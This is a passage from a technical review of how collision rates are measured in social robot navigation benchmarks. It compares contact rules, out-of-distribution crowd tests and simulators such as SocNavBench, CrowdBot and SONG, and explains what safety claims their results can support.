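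Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but it should stay stopped while a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. A robot similarly has to distinguish a nurse standing beside a bed from one about to push it.

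It is uncertain whether the tail is heavy for an indoor robot. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" even on his slide about roads, and a hospital corridor is a more limited place than a city. In an earlier post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that a vehicle must be able to detect when it faces something new, because fixing failures one by one may never make it safe enough.

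### Measures of coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells in a parameter grid that the tests have reached. It leaves out variation inside a cell and any factor that nobody thought to include. Before *PopNavShift*, for example, few designers would have included whether pedestrians were running late.

Full grids are usually too large to test, so software testers often use combinatorial coverage, which requires only that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together in at least one test. Ten factors with five levels each have 1,125 such pairs. Each episode contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen episodes can cover them all. This finds any failure that two factors are enough to cause, but it can miss a collision that requires a fast walker, a blind corner and a slow sensor together. Covering all 15,000 triples takes a few hundred episodes, which is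 still a small number for a crowd simulator. But these episodes are not random draws from the test distribution, so their collision rate is not an estimate of p.

Driving researchers also use catalogues of scenario types, such as "lane change" or "emergency braking". *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines coverage as the share of the catalogue's types that appear in recorded drives. It also lists the missing types, so engineers know what to record or simulate next. But this measure gives common and rare types equal weight, and full coverage of an incomplete catalogue can easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp therefore ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate.

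Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, tried to find out when a catalogue is complete. They added an imaginary undiscovered type to the known ones and calculated how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once. At 95% confidence, the answer was usually about 3,000 if the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 if it was 1 in 10,000, as the rule of three would predict. One of their examples used a published list of six city scenarios drawn up by hand, and they note that sorting data into a fixed list prevents anyone from discovering a new type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead uses software to group similar recordings into categories.

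In both papers, completeness means having seen every type above a chosen frequency. Rarer types can still make up a significant share of encounters if there are many of them. For example, 50,000 types that each occur once in a million encounters together make up 5% of all encounters. A set of 30,000 recordings would contain only about 3% of those types.

### Testing on unfamiliar crowds

Researchers can also run out-of-distribution tests, which put a policy in crowds that deliberately differ from those it trained with. Yao and colleagues ran three on their cautious policy. In one, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second; in another, all the pedestrians followed the social force model instead of ORCA; and in the third, people walked in tight groups. Each success rate comes from 1,250 episodes, averaged over three separately trained copies of the policy.

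| Crowd | CrowdNav++ success | Yao and colleagues' policy, success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 86.11% | 96.93% |
| Some people rushing | 73.17% | 87.17% |
| Social-force pedestrians | 92.48% | 98.96% |
| Groups | 81.84% | 94.13% |

Almost every failure was a collision. Letting a fifth of the crowd hurry raised the cautious policy's collision rate from 2.93% to 12.75%. But the results with social-force pedestrians show that an unfamiliar crowd is not necessarily harder to navigate.

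The three copies of CrowdNav++ had nearly equal success rates in the familiar crowd, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 15 points when the robots moved among groups of people. Testing in the familiar crowd could not have shown which copy would cope with groups.

In October 2026, *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* put Yao and colleagues' policy through three different changes:

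- crossing flow, in which 11 or 12 people walk across the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 metres per second;
- merging flow, in which 10 to 14 people converge on a narrow stretch of the route and continue along it;
- a speed change, in which three-quarters of the people go from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed during the episode.

| Crowd | CrowdNav++ success | Yao and colleagues' policy, success | New policy, success |
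|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 87.60% | 97.28% | 97.76% |
| Crossing flow | 60.56% | 70.64% | 77.68% |
| Merging flow | 62.24% | 77.36% | 84.80% |
| Speed change | 53.92% | 69.76% | 75.44% |

Yao and colleagues' policy had succeeded at least 87% of the time in the tests its designers chose, but its success rate fell to between 70% and 77% in these tests. With the speed change, it collided in 30% of episodes, about 11 times as often as in the familiar crowd.

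Part of the drop may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because a robot with a top speed of about 1 metre per second will find it hard to avoid people crossing at 1.8. Training another policy on crossing flows and comparing the two would separate these causes. The choice of tests may also favour the new policy, because it allows for prediction errors that are larger in one direction than another, as they tend to be in a crossing flow. Even so, that policy collided in 13% to 24% of episodes.

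### One person too many

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, changed only the number of people. They trained a policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre arena and tested it with up to 21, running 500 episodes at each of six crowd sizes. The robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 96.2% of episodes with 11 people and 86.4% with 21. In most of the other episodes with 21 people, it reached its goal but touched someone on the way.

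A variant of the same policy gives the most instructive result. The network's input has a fixed number of slots for nearby people, who are sorted by distance. The full version fills only a limited number of slots and leaves the rest at a constant value. The variant fills a slot for every person. With 17 people, it therefore uses a slot that stayed constant throughout training, which disrupts the scaling of the network's inputs.

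| People in the arena | Success without contact, full version | Success without contact, variant |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 17 | 94.0% | 25.4% |
| 19 | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 2.0% |

Running more episodes with 15 people would not have revealed the difference, however many were run. A tester who treated "11 to 20 people" as one kind of situation and happened to test only the lower half of the range would have approved both versions.

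Park, Racca and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, tested several changes to the crowd at once. They kept its density at the highest level used in training but added groups, people standing in the way and more erratic speeds. Their baseline policy's success rate fell from 76.16% to 54.00%. The test cannot separate the effects of these changes, but a real corridor at visiting time could easily combine all of them.

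### From chosen changes to unknown ones

A failed out-of-distribution test is direct evidence of a weakness, but a pass is harder to generalize from because each type of change counts as only one observation, however many episodes the tester runs. Suppose a tester picked three types of change at random from all those a robot will meet, and the policy passed all three tests. The 95% upper bound on the share of types it would fail would still be 63%.

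Designers choose changes they can think of and program, often with their own method in mind, so the changes they test are not a random sample. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the space of possible changes "cannot be exhaustively tested". Knowing why a policy copes with a change can justify more confidence. Zhang and colleagues can explain why a 17th person does not disrupt their full version, but the explanation does not cover a person who runs.

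A stronger test would draw changes at random from a log of those recorded where the robot will work, without involving the policy's designers. If the policy passed 59 such tests in a row, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the changes in the log.

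## How do a benchmark's rules change its collision rate?

A policy's collision rate depends on the benchmark's rules as well as on the simulated crowd. The rules set where the robot may drive, what counts as contact, when an episode ends and which contacts count against the robot. With the same crowd, changing these rules can shift the rate by more than the difference between two competing policies.

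### A square without walls

CrowdNav++ has no walls, so a robot can leave the 12-metre square to go round the crowd, and the trip still counts as an ordinary success if it reaches the goal. Li and Garcke found that robots left the square in 16.1% of successful trips with the CrowdNav++ policy and 31.8% with ORCA.

Li and Garcke then built Bounded CrowdNav, in which leaving the square counts as a collision, and retrained the learned policies there. The CrowdNav++ policy succeeded in 74.5% of episodes, compared with a reported 87.0% in the original benchmark. Relabelling alone could explain the whole drop. If every successful trip that left the square became a failure and nothing else changed, the success rate would be

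87.0% × (1 − 0.161) = 73.0%

The table repeats this calculation for the other policies. It assumes that each policy succeeded as often in the runs Li and Garcke checked as in the published results.

| Policy | Success without walls | Successful trips that left the square | Success if those trips count as failures | Success in Bounded CrowdNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
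| CrowdNav++ | 87.0% | 16.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Li and Garcke's policy, one move at a time | 86.2% | 18.7% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Li and Garcke's policy, five moves at a time | 90.6% | 19.8% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

Retraining gained the CrowdNav++ policy only 1.5 points over the relabelled figure, less than the 2.1-point standard deviation between its three training runs. The policy that plans five moves at a time gained 12 points, so it apparently learned to get through the crowd without leaving the square. Relabelling alone would have left these two policies level, but after retraining they were 10.2 points apart. (The paper's text gives the gap as 11.7 points, which does not match its table.)

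ORCA requires no training, and its result matches the calculation almost exactly, though some of that may be luck. Its rate of intrusion into people's personal space also fell from 19.61% to 1.35%. Walls alone would be unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the two ORCA robots probably had different settings.

The new rule removes a shortcut but makes failures harder to interpret. A robot can now fail by hitting a person, crossing the boundary or running out of time, and the table gives only the success rate. The CrowdNav++ policy's failure rate rose from 13.0% to 25.5%, but readers can't tell whether it hit more people. The rule also doesn't suit every building, because going round a crowd is impossible in a narrow corridor but may be the safest choice in an open lobby.

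Wang and colleagues report collisions with walls and with people separately for their 160 scenarios in the Arena simulator. The CrowdNav++ policy collided in 45.6% of scenarios and a newer policy, HEIGHT, in 25.0%. But CrowdNav++ mostly hit walls. It hit a pedestrian in 11.2% of scenarios, compared with 19.4% for HEIGHT, so the ranking reverses when only pedestrian collisions are counted. The separate rates can also mislead, because each episode ended at the first collision of either kind. A robot that hits a wall early in its trip never reaches the people farther along, so its pedestrian collision rate comes out too low.

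Whether a collision counts as hitting a person or an obstacle can also depend on labelling. In one test in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, the simulator modelled every fixed obstacle as a person standing still. The SARL policy hit these simulated people in 20.0% of episodes, but the results count these as obstacle collisions and list a human collision rate of 0.0%.

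### What counts as contact?

In CrowdNav++ the robot is a disc with a radius of 20 centimetres and people are discs with radii of 30 to 50 centimetres, so they touch when their centres are 50 to 70 centimetres apart. Wang and colleagues give pedestrians a radius of 25 centimetres. For a robot that drives straight and ignores everyone, the number of contacts is roughly proportional to the sum of the two radii. Reducing a pedestrian's radius from 50 centimetres to 25 would therefore remove about 36% of that robot's collisions.

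Other benchmarks use different shapes or add a margin. The simulator in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* gives each pedestrian two rectangular shoes, each 30 centimetres long, and registers a collision only when the robot touches a shoe. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) counts a collision whenever the robot comes within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian. Malmir and colleagues record a wall collision while the robot's edge is still 20 centimetres from the wall.

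The definition of a collision can change even within one paper. Wang and colleagues' policy hit pedestrians in 3.7% of episodes in their own simulator, which counts a collision when the robot's rectangular footprint overlaps a pedestrian's disc. In Arena, where any physical contact counts, the figure was 13.8%. In their trials with a real robot, a run failed if the robot came within 30 centimetres of a person. The crowds differed as well, so these figures do not show how much the contact rule mattered.

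The collision rate also depends on how often the simulator checks for contact. Suppose a robot and a person, with radii of 20 and 30 centimetres, approach each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second and neither changes course. In a quarter of a second, they move 62.5 centimetres relative to each other. A simulator that checks only at the end of each quarter-second step would miss about 7% of their contacts, all glancing. The original CrowdNav avoids this by using the smallest gap during the step. Malmir and colleagues use steps of a sixtieth of a second, in which the same pair would move about 4 centimetres relative to each other.

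Sometimes a "collision rate" is measured per decision instead of per episode. *MUSON* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that look at a single image and choose one of six actions, such as "move forward left" or "stop". Human evaluators judged whether each action would cause a collision. The best model had a collision rate of 6.09% per decision. If a trip involved ten such decisions with independent risks, the chance of at least one collision would be about 47%.

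### A human walker who fails the test

One way to check a contact rule is to apply it to people known to walk competently. Wang and colleagues built their simulator from videos that people filmed while walking through cities. In September 2026, they reported replaying the filming person's own path as if a robot had driven it. The path met the simulator's criteria in only 72% of episodes. The simulator counted 21% as collisions with pedestrians and 7% as collisions with fixed obstacles.

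The people filming presumably bumped into someone on fewer than a fifth of their 20-second walks. The robot's footprint, 70 centimetres long and 50 wide, may explain part of the difference. With that footprint, passing someone side by side counts as a collision if their centres are less than 50 centimetres apart, and people on a busy street often pass that closely. The positions are also uncertain because software estimated them from a single moving camera. An error of 20 centimetres could turn a close pass into an overlap.

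By the same criteria, the learned policy hit pedestrians less than a fifth as often as the human walkers did. This does not show that the policy is safer than a person, because it was trained under those criteria and received the same estimated positions that the simulator used to score it. It could therefore steer around errors in those estimates, which the walkers never saw.

False contacts can greatly inflate the measured rate of rare collisions. If a rule wrongly registers a contact in one trip in 1,000, a policy that actually collides in one trip in 10,000 will appear to collide about ten times as often as it does. A tester could estimate the rate of false contacts by replaying recorded human paths, as Wang and colleagues did, and watching the video of each supposed collision.

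### What happens after the first contact?

CrowdNav ends an episode at the first collision, so no successful trip includes a collision. Other benchmarks let the robot continue after one. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* ends the episode when the robot comes too close to a pedestrian but not when it hits a wall.

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) studied the effect of this choice in vision-and-language navigation, where a simulated robot follows written directions through a building. A trip usually counts as successful if the robot stops within 3 metres of the right place, even if it touched something on the way. The paper tested six published systems on 1,839 episodes and found that 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful trips included at least one contact. The first contact typically came between a third of the way and almost halfway through the trip,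 well before the destination.

Counting a trip as successful only if the robot touches nothing changes the ranking. Of the six systems, OmniNav had the highest success rate, 67.5%, but it ranked fourth under the stricter rule because only about 29% of its trips were both successful and free of contact. These contacts were with walls and furniture, since the benchmark contains no moving people.

Pham and colleagues also changed what the simulator does when a robot drives into something. The usual setting lets the robot slide along the obstacle. When they made obstacles block the robot, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results on this task, only three state which setting they used.

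The method of detecting contact made an even larger difference. Some programs infer a collision when the robot tries to move but stays where it is. A robot that slides on contact still moves, so this method missed 78% to 88% of the episodes in which the simulator had registered contact. For one system, it detected contact in 6.4% of successful trips instead of 41.7%.

If episodes continue after contact, the tester also has to decide how to count repeated contacts, and that choice can determine whether a change to the robot looks like an improvement. Pham and colleagues added a guard that stops a robot from pressing against an obstacle. With obstacles set to block the robot, the guard cut OmniNav's time in contact from 18.7 to 7.1 time steps per episode. But the number of separate contacts rose from 3.4 to 6.3, because the guard broke long presses into several short ones.

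### Who walked into whom?

Few people would blame a robot that stands still while someone walks into it, and *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* therefore separates active from passive collisions. A collision is active if two conditions hold:

- the robot is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second;
- the person is within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree sector in front of the robot.

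Every other contact with a person is passive. Its best policy had 3.3% active and 0.9% passive collisions, although the active figure also includes contact with fixed obstacles. The definition is easy to apply, but it counts some collisions that the robot causes as passive, such as when the robot cuts across someone's path and the person runs into its side.

The distinction between active and passive collisions also affects what the robot learns. During training, the robot lost 50 points for an active collision, 9 for a timeout and only 3.5 for a passive collision, so it was penalized less for letting someone walk into it than for running out of time.

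Whether a benchmark counts collisions that aren't the robot's fault makes a large difference to the collision rate in Malmir and colleagues' results. In 38% of the pedestrian collisions in their tests with ten people, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. Leaving these out would reduce the collision rate from 17.4% to about 10.8%. In 94% of the collisions, the robot was within the pedestrian's field of view.

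Malmir and colleagues then added an emergency rule. The robot stopped driving forward whenever its estimated time to a collision fell below a threshold.

| Stop if a collision is closer than | Success | Pedestrian collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 second | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
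| 2.0 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping earlier nearly doubled the collision rate, because the simulated people kept walking into the stopped robot. Malmir and colleagues regard a temporary stop as the safer failure around real people. Minimizing this benchmark's collision rate would therefore remove a precaution that a real robot probably needs.

Simulator code can also determine who is blamed for a collision without anyone noticing. *EvoPlan* (2026) sorts collisions by cause in HA-VLN, a simulator that adds moving people to navigation tasks. The category for people who walked into a stationary robot is always empty, because the simulator registers a collision only when the robot attempts a move and something blocks it. A person can walk into a waiting robot without adding to the count, so the same behaviour that raised the collision rate in Malmir and colleagues' simulator would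 not raise it here.

The choice of collision category also changes how useful a safety feature appears. Without a shield to block dangerous moves, one policy in *EvoPlan* collided in 37.8% of 1,839 episodes. In 13.1% of episodes, the robot collided while driving towards a person in front of it and could have avoided the collision by stopping. The shield reduced these avoidable collisions by 82%, but total collisions by only 51%.

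### Robots that freeze

The RDA planner avoided every collision among ten robots but timed out in every episode. A less extreme case is the dynamic window approach (DWA), a classic planner that picks the best of the speeds and turns the robot can reach within a moment. In two sets of tests in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, DWA had a 0.0% collision rate with both people and obstacles, but it timed out in 32.1% of episodes in one set and 52.7% in the other.

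With more time, those unfinished trips could all have arrived safely or all have ended in collisions, so DWA's collision rate in the first set could be anywhere from about 0% to 32.1% if every trip ran to its end. The 0.0% is a sound estimate only if trips are stopped at the time limit. In a hospital, staff would have to rescue the robot or wait for it to move, and people could trip over it while it stood in a busy corridor.

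Measures of politeness can reward freezing too. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* scores how often a robot stops when someone is in front of it. DWA scored 64.5%, twice the best learned policy's score, but timed out in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for the learned policy. The paper concludes that part of DWA's apparent courtesy is freezing.

The opposite error is to push a robot to keep moving even when that risks a collision. Malmir and colleagues used a reward function that penalized a timeout as heavily as a collision. They think this helps explain why their policy almost never timed out but often collided.

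Low collision rates and low success rates also occur together on outdoor routes. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), the model InternVLA-N1 had a relatively low success rate and a pedestrian collision rate of 8.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best model designed for sidewalks. The benchmark also reports how close robots came to people, but only for successful trips, and the failed trips probably include many of the closest approaches.

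### What an average hides

A collision rate measured with one crowd size cannot simply be scaled to another. Malmir and colleagues' policy hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people. If each person added the same independent risk, the rate with ten people would be 8.8%. The measured rate was 17.4%, about twice as high, probably because avoiding one person can push the robot towards another.

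An average collision rate over several crowd sizes therefore depends on how often each size occurs. For this policy, the average would be about 11% if half the episodes had five people and half had ten. It would be 5.8% in a building where the robot had ten people in its way on one trip in ten and five on the rest. According to Malmir and colleagues, the paper on SafeCrowdNav, a well-known policy, describes scenes with five or ten people and reports a single collision rate of 1.4% without stating which scenes it covers.

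Averages also don't show how severe the impacts were. When Malmir and colleagues disabled their policy's time-to-collision input, the robot drove into people at about 0.7 metres per second, with about 12 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.2 metres per second. Their simulator does not calculate impact forces, because realistic contact made 10,000 parallel simulations unstable. Pham and colleagues' measure doesn't include force, speed or damage either. Most simulators could easily record the speeds of the robot and the person just before contact, which would at least distinguish light contact from a hard impact.

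### What a paper has to state

The crowd's behaviour is also part of the rules. *COLSON* (Matsumoto, Tomita and colleagues, 2025) reported collision rates from 0% to 81.0% for the same ORCA robot among five people crossing a circle, depending on whether the people could see the robot and whether they followed ORCA or the social force model. Readers can learn almost nothing from any one of these rates without knowing its settings.

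To make a collision rate interpretable, a paper needs to state:

- the shapes and sizes of the robot and the people, any safety margin, and how often the simulator checks for contact;
- whether walls and boundaries exist, and what happens when the robot reaches them;
- whether contact ends the episode, and if not, whether the robot slides or stops and how repeated contacts are counted;
- the time limit and the length of the route;
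- the number of people, the space they share, how they move and whether they react to the robot;
- the number of episodes with each outcome, with people, walls and timeouts listed separately;
- the speeds of the robot and the person just before each contact.

In a few lines, a paper can give readers most of what they need to apply their own collision rule. For example, it might report that 10,000 trips of up to 25 seconds among ten people ended in 9,120 arrivals without contact, 420 contacts with a person, 150 contacts with a wall and 310 timeouts, and that the robot was moving at less than 0.1 metres per second in 150 of the 420 contacts with people. The collision rate would then be 5.7% for contact of any kind, 4.2% for contact with people, and 2.7% for contact with people while the robot was moving at 0.1 metres per second or more.

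## What safety claim does each benchmark support?

Researchers have built many other benchmarks since CrowdNav. These differ most importantly in how the simulated people behave, because that determines what a collision means.

### Replaying recorded people

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replays real pedestrians from the ETH and UCY recordings. Each person follows the recorded path at the recorded speed and never responds to the robot. The researchers chose 33 episodes by hand and left out nearly empty scenes. An episode lasts up to a minute and contains 44 people on average. In one episode, the robot must travel from the exit of a building to the end of a pavement.

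The benchmark ends an episode if the robot hits a wall, but not if it touches a person. An episode succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time without touching anyone. The benchmark also reports the distance to the nearest person and the time to collision, which is how long the robot and a person would take to collide if both kept their current velocity.

Biswas and colleagues tested four controllers, including SA-CADRL, a version of CADRL with added social rules, and a simple planner that ignores people.

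| Controller | Successful episodes | Episodes with a pedestrian collision | Timeouts or wall collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 32 of 33 | 0 | 1 |
| ORCA | 24 of 33 | 8 | 1 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 of 33 | 14 | 1 |
| Planner that ignores people | 9 of 33 | 23 | 1 |

Every controller faced the same episodes, so this small test is enough to show that the social-force robot collided less often than the ORCA robot. The ORCA robot hit someone in eight episodes where the social-force robot did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two controllers were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

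The test is not enough to show that either controller is safe. After 33 episodes without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 8.7%, or about 17 collisions a day for a robot making 200 trips. (The paper's table also lists one pedestrian collision for the social-force robot, although its text says there were none. With one collision, the bound would be 13.6%.)

The bound also assumes that the episodes are random draws, but these were hand-picked. SocNavBench can generate more episodes by choosing random starts and goals, but the people still come from the same 33 stretches of recording, which total about half an hour at most. Running ten thousand of these episodes could give a precise estimate of how often the robot collides with those people, but would add little evidence about anyone else.

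### Crowds that follow rules

In *Crowd against the machine*, Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) built CrowdBot, a simulator in which the experimenter chooses how the crowd behaves. A small robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second travels 40 metres along a 10-metre-wide corridor containing 50 to 350 people. The 100 scenarios vary in crowd density, walking directions, steering rules and whether the crowd reacts to the robot.

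The researchers compared a robot that drives straight ahead and ignores everyone with two others. One used DWA, which treats people as stationary, and the other used reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO), a close relative of ORCA. They reported collisions per second instead of per trip, and estimated the energy of each impact. If a robot of mass M and a body part of effective mass m approach each other at speed v, the energy is

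E = ½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

A collision at 1 metre per second between a 20-kilogram robot and a 13-kilogram lower leg has an energy of about 3.9 joules. Dividing the energy per second by the collisions per second gives the average energy per collision.

| Controller | Collisions per second | Energy per second | Average energy per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.624 | 2.568 J | 4.1 J |
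| DWA | 0.610 | 2.285 J | 3.7 J |
| RVO | 0.311 | 0.901 J | 2.9 J |

These averages include very dense crowds. Even RVO's rate amounts to about 12 collisions in the 40 seconds that the trip takes at full speed. The ranking also depends on the unit. The robot that ignored everyone had the most collisions per second, but DWA had the most in total because its trips took longer.

In the sparsest crowd, all three robots received the top score for avoiding contact, including the one that ignored people. The scores cannot all have been perfect, because the paper reports some variation among them. The simulated people avoided the robots, as they did with Mavrogiannis and colleagues' blind robot.

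*Improving the Robustness of Social Robot Navigation Systems* (Tsoi and Vázquez, 2021) describes a simulator called SEAN. Its pedestrians plan a route through a laboratory, warehouse or city scene and use social forces to avoid collisions. SEAN draws the starting conditions of each episode at random and records them, so researchers can test another policy on the same episode later.

Its successor, SEAN 2.0, generates particular social situations. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) lists SEAN 2.0's measures as collision rate, completed tasks, path efficiency and time spent not moving. The last helps identify a robot that avoids collisions by freezing.

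The Arena simulators also use rule-driven pedestrians, with adjustable social-force models. Cai and colleagues list success and collision rates as the measures in Arena-Bench, the series' benchmark. A policy with no collisions in the 160 Arena scenarios that Wang and colleagues ran would have had an upper bound of 1.9% on its collision rate.

### Curious people, frightened people and moving obstacles

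Most rule-driven pedestrians treat a robot as another obstacle or another walker, but HuNavSim lets the experimenter give simulated people other reactions. Cai and colleagues recommend it for testing how a policy handles people who are curious, afraid or blocking the way. Experimenters can therefore use it to simulate in advance the kind of deliberate blocking that Liu, Hong and colleagues' robot could not handle.

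An overall collision rate from HuNavSim depends on how many curious or frightened people the experimenter puts in. It is more useful to measure the collision probability separately for each reaction and combine the results:

P(collision) = Σ P(reaction) × P(collision given that reaction)

Suppose people block the robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot has no collisions in 3,000 simulated trips with a blocker. The upper bound on the collision rate for those trips is 0.1%, so blocking adds at most one collision per million trips overall. The calculation depends on simulated blockers behaving like real ones, but the operator can measure how often blocking happens by watching the robot at work.

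DynaBARN reports how often a robot reaches its goal among obstacles that move from one waypoint to the next. This is a reasonable test of whether the robot can detect and avoid moving objects. However, the benchmark contains no people, and its obstacles follow fixed routes, whereas pedestrians may hesitate, change their minds or step aside. A perfect score would therefore support no claim about pedestrians, however many episodes the robot completed.

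### Photorealistic buildings

Photorealistic simulators give the robot camera images instead of everyone's exact position, so a collision can also result from failing to see someone.

Habitat 3.0 has 59 synthetic indoor scenes and 12 human figures animated with recorded body movements. Its social navigation task is to follow a person through a home, and Cai and colleagues list collision rate and following rate as its measures. A robot that follows someone is usually behind them, so a low collision rate in this task is weak evidence that the robot would avoid people walking towards it.

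*SONG*, released in July 2026, simulates people running errands. For each episode, a language model uses a map of the building to generate activities, such as walking from reception to a workstation. A planner turns these into paths on which the people avoid one another, and a motion model animates their bodies. The paths are then fixed, so the people don't react to the robot. The robot's start and goal are usually close to these paths to make encounters likely.

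The simulator draws each person as a cloud of small coloured blobs. It registers a collision when more than a set number of blobs have their centres inside the robot's volume. A trip fails if the robot touches a person even once, but the robot may touch walls and furniture up to four times and still succeed.

The platform's developers tested four published policies on 200 easy, 200 medium and 100 hard episodes. They also asked five people to steer the robot with a keyboard, using only its camera view and the direction of the goal.

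| Controller | Success, easy | Hit a person, easy | Success, hard | Hit a person, hard | Failed on obstacles, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 47.5% | 3.0% | 34.0% | 63.0% |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 45.0% | 3.0% | 29.0% | 68.0% |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Human operators | 95.5% | 2.5% | 80.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% |

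A perfect pedestrian score can be misleading, as NoMaD's 0.0% in the hard episodes shows. In 96 of those 100 episodes, the robot failed by hitting walls or furniture, perhaps often before it met anyone. Of the other four, three ended with an arrival and one with a timeout. Four trips without a pedestrian collision give an upper bound of 53% on the pedestrian collision rate.

The human operators hit someone in 18.5% of the hard episodes. This is probably much higher than their rate would be in a real corridor, because they had a narrow view and the simulated people never made way for them.

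### What a perfect score could rule out

The bounds in the table are at 95% confidence and assume that episodes are independent random draws. This assumption gives SocNavBench and CrowdBot too much credit, because their designers chose the scenarios deliberately. SEAN, HuNavSim and Habitat 3.0 are simulators rather than fixed tests, so the experimenter sets the number of episodes, n. If no collisions occur, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3/n.

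| Benchmark | Pedestrian model | React to the robot? | Episodes | Collision measure | Bound after a perfect score | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench | Replayed recordings | No | 33 | Contact with a replayed person | 8.7% | The robot keeps out of the way of these recorded people |
| CrowdBot | RVO or social force | In some scenarios | 100 | Contact in the physics engine, with its energy | 3% | The robot avoids contact in this set of corridor crowds |
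| SEAN and SEAN 2.0 | Route planner and social forces | Depends on the force from the robot | n | Collision rate | 3/n | The robot and these pedestrians together avoid collisions |
| Arena | Adjustable social forces | Depends on the settings | 160 in Wang and colleagues' tests | Physical contact | 1.9% | As for SEAN |
| HuNavSim | People with chosen reactions | Yes | n | Mainly distance and personal-space measures | 3/n, if contacts are counted | The robot copes with a stated reaction |
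| Habitat 3.0 | Animated people with set goals | Depends on the walking script | n | Collision rate while following | 3/n | The robot can follow this simulated person without contact |
| SONG | Planned errands on fixed paths | No | 500 | Body points inside the robot's volume | 0.6% | The robot can see and avoid people who ignore it |
| DynaBARN | None | No | Not relevant to people | Success rate | None for people | The robot avoids moving obstacles |

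Tsoi and Vázquez compare robots with online services, for which engineers may promise 99.999% availability. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.999% of a robot's trips are free of collisions, a tester would need about 300,000 episodes without a collision. At the same confidence, a perfect score would show a collision-free rate of at least 99.4% in SONG and 91.3% in SocNavBench.

### Real paths or reactions

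Replayed pedestrians follow real recorded paths, including the pauses, groups and changes of pace that simple rules leave out, but they keep to those paths even when the robot is in the way. Simulated pedestrians can step aside, but when and how far they move depends on rules a programmer chose.

Biswas and colleagues defend replay by assuming that people prefer the paths they took when no robot was there. A considerate robot should not make them leave those paths, so a collision with a replayed person is a sign of poor navigation even if a real person would have dodged. They consider this assumption reasonable in large, busy spaces where people walk in streams, and in hospitals where a laundry robot should give way to staff and patients. The assumption fails in a supermarket aisle, where a person walking down the middle would normally move over to let someone pass.

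The researchers left out pedestrian reactions because no perfect pedestrian model exists, and any model would add assumptions about walking speeds and acceptable distances. For a later version, they planned to have simulated people follow their recorded paths until a collision is imminent, then switch to a reactive model. This would remove many unrealistic contacts. But the last second before contact, which largely decides whether a collision happens, would then come from the model rather than the recordings.

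SONG is limited because a planner generates the people's paths and the people do not react to the robot. But it can test a robot with realistic visual input, which none of the two-dimensional benchmarks can do.

Real people's reactions to a robot also depend on who they are. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* reports several cases of robots that had a good safety record around their developers and then hit visitors. The developers had apparently learned, without noticing, to keep a safe distance. A collision rate measured among them would have been accurate for that group, but like a rate from an ORCA crowd, it would have depended on people who knew how to stay out of the robot's way.

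### How papers choose and report their tests

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) searched one engineering database for work published between January 2020 and July 2025. It found 130 papers and analysed the 85 that proposed a navigation algorithm.

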